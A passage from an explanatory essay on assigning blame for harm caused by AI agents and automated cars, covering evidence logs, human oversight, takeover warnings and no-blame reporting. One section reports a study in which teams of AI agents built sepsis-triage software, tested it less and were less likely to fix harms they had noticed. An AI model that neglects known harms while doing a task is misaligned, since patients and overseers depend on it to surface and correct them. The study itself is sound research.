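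This works only if the insurer knows which operators have logs. Suppose four more operators have no log, and their share of the fault also averages 45%. After the operators with 0% and 30% publish, the average for the six silent ones is 55%. The operator with 60% now does better by keeping quiet, because he can pass for someone without a log. The insurer also overestimates the fault of the operators who really have no log, assuming 55% when their average is 45%.

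Silence also reveals little when a party wrongly believes that it has no record, as Tesla did in *Benavides*.

A party that expects a record to count against it may decide not to keep one, and it is hard to tell apart from a party that wants to save money or protect privacy. The American rules apply only to cars that have a recorder, and a carmakers' association warned that some makers might disable recorders they could not redesign in time. NHTSA gave this as one reason for postponing the longer recordings. The association was complaining about cost, and nothing suggests that its members wanted to hide evidence, but investigators would still have lost the data.

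Courts can penalize a party for losing a record it should have kept by drawing an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt that party. In American federal courts, if a party carelessly loses electronic data it should have preserved for a lawsuit, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. But the judge may tell the jury to draw an adverse inference only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. This protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also protects anyone whose intent is hard to prove. The rule doesn't apply to data that nobody recorded. The EU's rule has the same gap, because it presumes a defect when a company defies a disclosure order, and a company can't disclose a log it never made.

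A duty to record would close that gap, but courts would still have to decide what a missing entry means. In another of Zhao's examples, a firm loses an hour of its approval log while moving to new storage. Zhao would call an email from that hour undecidable rather than unapproved, and would count the lost log as a separate failure. That is fair to an employee who had no control over the storage, but too generous to the firm, which would benefit whenever the lost entries were unfavorable to it. It would be better for courts to hold the missing entries against whoever had a duty to keep the log, not against the clerk whose approval might have been in it.

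### Who should hold the log

*Custody* means holding a log and deciding who may read it. Each possible custodian has a different weakness:

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Understands the data and can compare many customers | May be the defendant |
| Deployer | Knows its own settings, staff and approvals | May want to blame its staff or the maker |
| User | Doesn't need a company's permission to see the record | Can delete it, and may be unable to interpret it |
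| Third party | Has no stake in the dispute | Costs money and may see private data |

An AI provider's copy of a log can still be useful as evidence against a deployer. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 exchanges with its model, and all of them matched their outside log exactly. A deployer that rewrote its log could not have changed those copies. They would be less reassuring in a dispute over whether the provider's own model was defective.

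*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people who run AI agents on their own computers are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what the agents did. Zhang's system protects the log from the agent, but not from the owner, who can stop the program and rebuild the log. The log is therefore more useful to an owner trying to find out what happened than to a stranger deciding whether to believe the owner.

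In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives a car's owner or lessee ownership of the data in its event data recorder, and other people can read them only under certain exceptions. A driver wrongly accused by the maker can use these data as a defense, though one who was at fault has a reason to refuse access. The act doesn't give owners the same control over the much richer data that some cars send to their makers.

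The parties can also split custody of the log. The letting agency could keep it in encrypted form and send only the fingerprints to an outsider every day. The outsider couldn't read the tenants' details, but the agency could no longer alter an old entry undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for parties that can agree on one in advance. A fingerprint proves only that an entry existed, though, so somebody has to keep a spare copy of the contents. The bank's payment records would help check whether the log is complete, because the agency doesn't write them.

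Most of this takes little time, storage or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a delay of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage for each entry. Publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum one. For cars, NHTSA estimates that the longer recordings will cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle.

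The loss of privacy is a more serious problem. A log that could clear the clerk also records how fast he works all day, and his employer could use it to discipline him over something unrelated. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system gives each entry its own encryption key, so the agency could disclose three entries out of a thousand. But a dishonest agency would choose the three that suited it. The tenant or a neutral examiner should therefore help choose which entries to open, and can use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody altered them.

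### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Makers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Zhao, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

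Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute or who should write them. A company could apparently comply with a log written entirely by its own software, the kind of log that revealed none of the 28 falsehoods. Six months may also be too short for a victim who discovers the harm late. The letting agency's payment agent would probably not count as high-risk.

### What a perfect record leaves open

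Suppose every record in the deposit case is genuine and complete. The tenant typed the right number, the agent attached the wrong one, the screen displayed the wrong number, and the clerk pressed "approve" four seconds later. Forty payments in a four-hour morning leave six minutes for each, which seems ample unless the clerk also had to answer the phone. People who accept all of these facts can still disagree about how much care the agency could reasonably expect from him.

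In one test, *AUDITA* kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, and the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore has a lot of power over who gets the blame. The clerk broke his duty if it was to verify every account number, but he may not have if it was to check the name and the sum. A deployer could set duties that no clerk has time to fulfil, and then produce an accurate log showing that the clerk failed to fulfil them.

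## Matching control to responsibility in system design

Designers can spare people unfair blame by giving them enough information, time and power to prevent the harms they will have to answer for. This also makes false accounts less plausible. For example, someone who had a clear warning and a working stop button is hard to believe if they claim they couldn't have prevented the harm.

### Handing control back to a driver

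A driver has to know whether he or the car is driving. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, the driver remains responsible because the system doesn't completely take over. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The international motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while such a system is driving. If a car offers both kinds of system, a driver who confuses them could sincerely believe that the car was supposed to watch the road.

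A single "on" light cannot show when the driver and the system share control. In the Katy crash, the system was engaged while the driver's foot overrode its speed. A display that showed separately who controlled steering and who controlled speed would have been much clearer.

The driver also needs time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on people taking over from automated cars. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake more than a tenth of the way. In one collection of 520 cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

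The average response time is a poor guide for designers because some drivers take far longer than most. Suppose ten drivers need 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7 seconds. Their average is 2.7 seconds, but if the car gave them three seconds, two would not have touched the controls when time ran out, and two more would only just have started to brake.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Sanghavi and others in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. Liang and colleagues found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, which averaged six seconds in the studies they compared. With a much longer warning, a driver who sees no danger may mistake the request for a false alarm.

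Some cars give drivers far less time than this to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two real cars reached the limits of their steering systems and drifted out of their lanes. The takeover warnings came 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left their lanes. An average driver who relied on the warning would have acted about two seconds too late.

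A late handover creates a moral crumple zone because the driver becomes responsible for the car before he can control it. Avery's work on fumble bias suggests that observers will blame him for whatever happens in between. The blame is fairer if he was supposed to be watching the road throughout, but a carmaker that knows drivers rely on the warning can't reasonably treat half a second as a chance to respond.

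Drivers who take over without being asked can also inherit a dangerous situation. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 6,206 takeovers from driver assistance on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the car came within fewer seconds of a collision in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

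The most dangerous moment therefore often comes when the log records the human as being in control. This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, since a car that is closing in keeps doing so until it has braked enough. The time of the switch can also mislead because, in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the assistance switched off.

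Finally, the car needs a safe way to stop if nobody takes over. UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to turn off any entertainment on their own displays as soon as they request a takeover, and to stop if the driver doesn't respond. If the car had no safe way to stop, the maker could blame the driver for every crash after an unanswered request. Including a safe stop makes the maker answerable for how well it works, which is fairer because the maker designed it.

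### When approval is a real check

Many policies require a person to approve or supervise an algorithm's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 of them and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies can do harm because they make faulty algorithms seem safe and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He would have agencies show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

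Green's criticism is most convincing when the AI can detect things the reviewer can't. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of an AI that detects tumours from patterns no human can see. A hospital can ask a doctor to verify the result, but she has no way to do so.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how much the reviewer's own information matters. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, while a red or green light gave a system's opinion. The researchers varied how easy the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. This table converts their results into the share of correct answers, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally common:

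| Inspector alone, in theory | System alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 71% |
| 69% | 87% | 84% |
| 87% | 69% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 90% |

Human review clearly improved on the accurate system only when the inspector was accurate too. The weak inspectors made that system's results worse because they overestimated their own ability and overruled it too often.

People can also trust a machine too much. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which participants followed a robot guide during a simulated fire even though it had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. To make people think for themselves, Htin suggests "friction", such as having judges record their reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score.

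The letting agency's clerk could be a useful reviewer if his screen showed the account number the tenant typed next to the one the agent attached. He would need no expertise to notice a difference. But a simple program could compare the numbers more reliably and leave the clerk time for questions that need judgment, such as whether a tenant's sudden change of bank looks like fraud.

Approval can also make people feel responsible for harm they couldn't have prevented. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants with one available action made better choices than the others, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed in the last emergency. Those with two, four or six felt about equally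 responsible.

The researchers had arranged the last emergency so that the drone would crash whatever the participants did. Those with several options still felt more responsible. They may have assumed that they had picked the wrong one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which give overseers something to choose but no real influence. An employer could use them to get a sincere confession from an employee who had no control.

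A deployer can test whether approval works by planting errors. Suppose the agency adds 50 test payments with wrong account numbers to the clerk's queue over several months, blocks them from going out, and the clerk catches three. If the agency then keeps the approval step unchanged, the step mainly serves to provide someone to blame.

### Measuring what the reviewer contributed

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person determined the outcome beyond what the system's information did. In the simplest case, X is the final decision, Y is the system's recommendation, and

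responsibility = H(X given Y) ÷ H(X).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A decision that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of one bit. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once the recommendation is known. The score is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the decision and 1 if the two are independent.

Suppose a system recommends accepting half of all loan applications and rejecting the other half, and a reviewer departs from each kind of recommendation 2% of the time. The final decisions are still evenly balanced, so H(X) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

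−0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98) ≈ 0.14,

so the reviewer's score is about 0.14. Other rates of departure give these scores:

| How often the reviewer departs | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The last two rows show that the score doesn't measure skill. A reviewer who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1. A reviewer who always does the opposite of the recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation still determines the result.

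The score also depends on how one defines the outcome. Suppose the letting agency's agent recommends paying every time, and the clerk blocks 2% of payments at random but never changes the account they go to. If the outcome is whether a payment goes out, the clerk scores 1, because only his decisions vary. If the outcome is which account the payments go to, he scores 0.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model assumes stable behaviour and ignores time, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who had four seconds from one who had an hour. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show whether the clerk could have stopped the payment that went wrong.

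A low score doesn't show who deserves the blame. A clerk who approves everything scores 0 whether the screen hid the account number or he never bothered to look. Comparing his score with that of an ideal reviewer who had the same information can help distinguish these cases. In the factory experiment, an ideal reviewer who was poor at spotting defects and had an accurate system would have scored 12%, but the real reviewers scored 46% because they intervened too much. If even an ideal reviewer would score close to zero, the deployer has created a job with almost no influence. If an ideal reviewer would score much higher than the clerk, the agency should find out whether he was careless or had too little time.

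### Assigning duties in advance

A deployer can prevent some disputes by limiting what an AI agent can do. Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. In the deposit case, the agency could have let the agent pay only into the account the tenant had entered. That limit would have stopped the agent from sending her money to the former tenant, and a manager who removed it could not plausibly call the mistake unavoidable.

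Limits on single actions are not enough, because an agent that may pay up to £2,000 at a time could still send fifty payments by mistake. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

Duties are harder to divide when an agent works inside an account on somebody else's platform. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes letting account holders use an agent to do things they could do themselves, as long as they can withdraw permission at any time. Under the paper's preferred scheme, "certified delegation", the agent must meet requirements for security, privacy and record-keeping. The platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it may exclude agents that fail the requirements.

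A written agreement based on this scheme could also settle some questions of blame. Suppose a traveller lets an agent book flights through her airline account for up to £600:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| She approved a non-refundable £550 ticket and changed her mind | The account holder |
| The agent spent £900 | The agent's provider |
| She withdrew permission, but the airline still let the agent book | The platform |

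These assignments illustrate how the scheme might work, but real cases would often involve two failures at once. For example, the airline might also have been able to block the £900 booking. Zhang and Xu support their scheme with an economic model and simulations, not with evidence from real platforms. The agreement would be unfair if the strongest party wrote it and gave the traveller duties she could not perform, such as checking the agent's code.

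Somebody also needs the authority to stop the whole system. When several parties each look after one part, all of them may truthfully say their part worked, even if the system as a whole failed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents. The agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They could not meet both the safety target and the budget, so they had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

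With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software produced by a team of one manager and eight programmers than for software produced by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. The Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to try to fix a harm they had noticed.

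Neither telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points across the models, though the results were uneven. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable solution.

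All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and agents don't worry about losing their jobs or being sued, so the result is only weak evidence about human teams. A person named as responsible for the system could easily become a scapegoat if they must ask permission to stop it or lose a bonus for every hour it is off.

Relying on one person is also risky if that person makes a mistake. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) examines how to distribute control so that at least a chosen number of agents are responsible whenever harm occurs. It proves that if redistributing control can achieve this, giving control to exactly that number of agents is enough. A company that wants two responsible people would therefore not need to put more than two in control. But the proof doesn't show that both will pay attention, and each may assume the other is checking.

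### Reporting mistakes without punishment

People also hide mistakes because admitting them is expensive. Suppose the clerk realises he has approved a wrong payment. Admitting it would cost him a £500 bonus. Keeping quiet carries a 20% chance of being found out and losing £1,500, an average cost of £300, so he says nothing. If the agency promised to cut the cost of a prompt admission to £100, he would do better to report the mistake, and the bank might still recover the money.

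American aviation has used this approach since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of a violation from another source, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must not have committed another in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

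Protection can weaken deterrence. A mistake used to cost the clerk £300 on average and now costs him £100, so he has less reason to be careful. The reports may still prevent more mistakes than the extra carelessness causes, especially if they show that the approval screen confuses everyone. The FAA's conditions also preserve some deterrence, because they offer no protection for deliberate violations and little for repeated ones.

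A protected report can still be slanted. The clerk could admit approving the payment but falsely claim that the screen had hidden the account number. Removing names makes such claims harder to check, so investigators should examine the screen rather than treat the report as proof of what it displayed. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often mistakes happen, because staff at an honest workplace may report more of them than staff at a dangerous one.

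The aviation scheme helps least after an accident, when the pressure to shift blame is greatest. Companies also face different incentives from individual employees. Htin proposes that deployers report major AI failures and near misses to a central database, and that developers who ignore a known failure be considered negligent. Other companies could learn from these reports, but a company that files one may create evidence against itself.

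Legislators could bar victims from using a company's report in court while still letting them obtain the original logs. The company would then lose little by reporting, but it could not suppress evidence of its fault by reporting it first.
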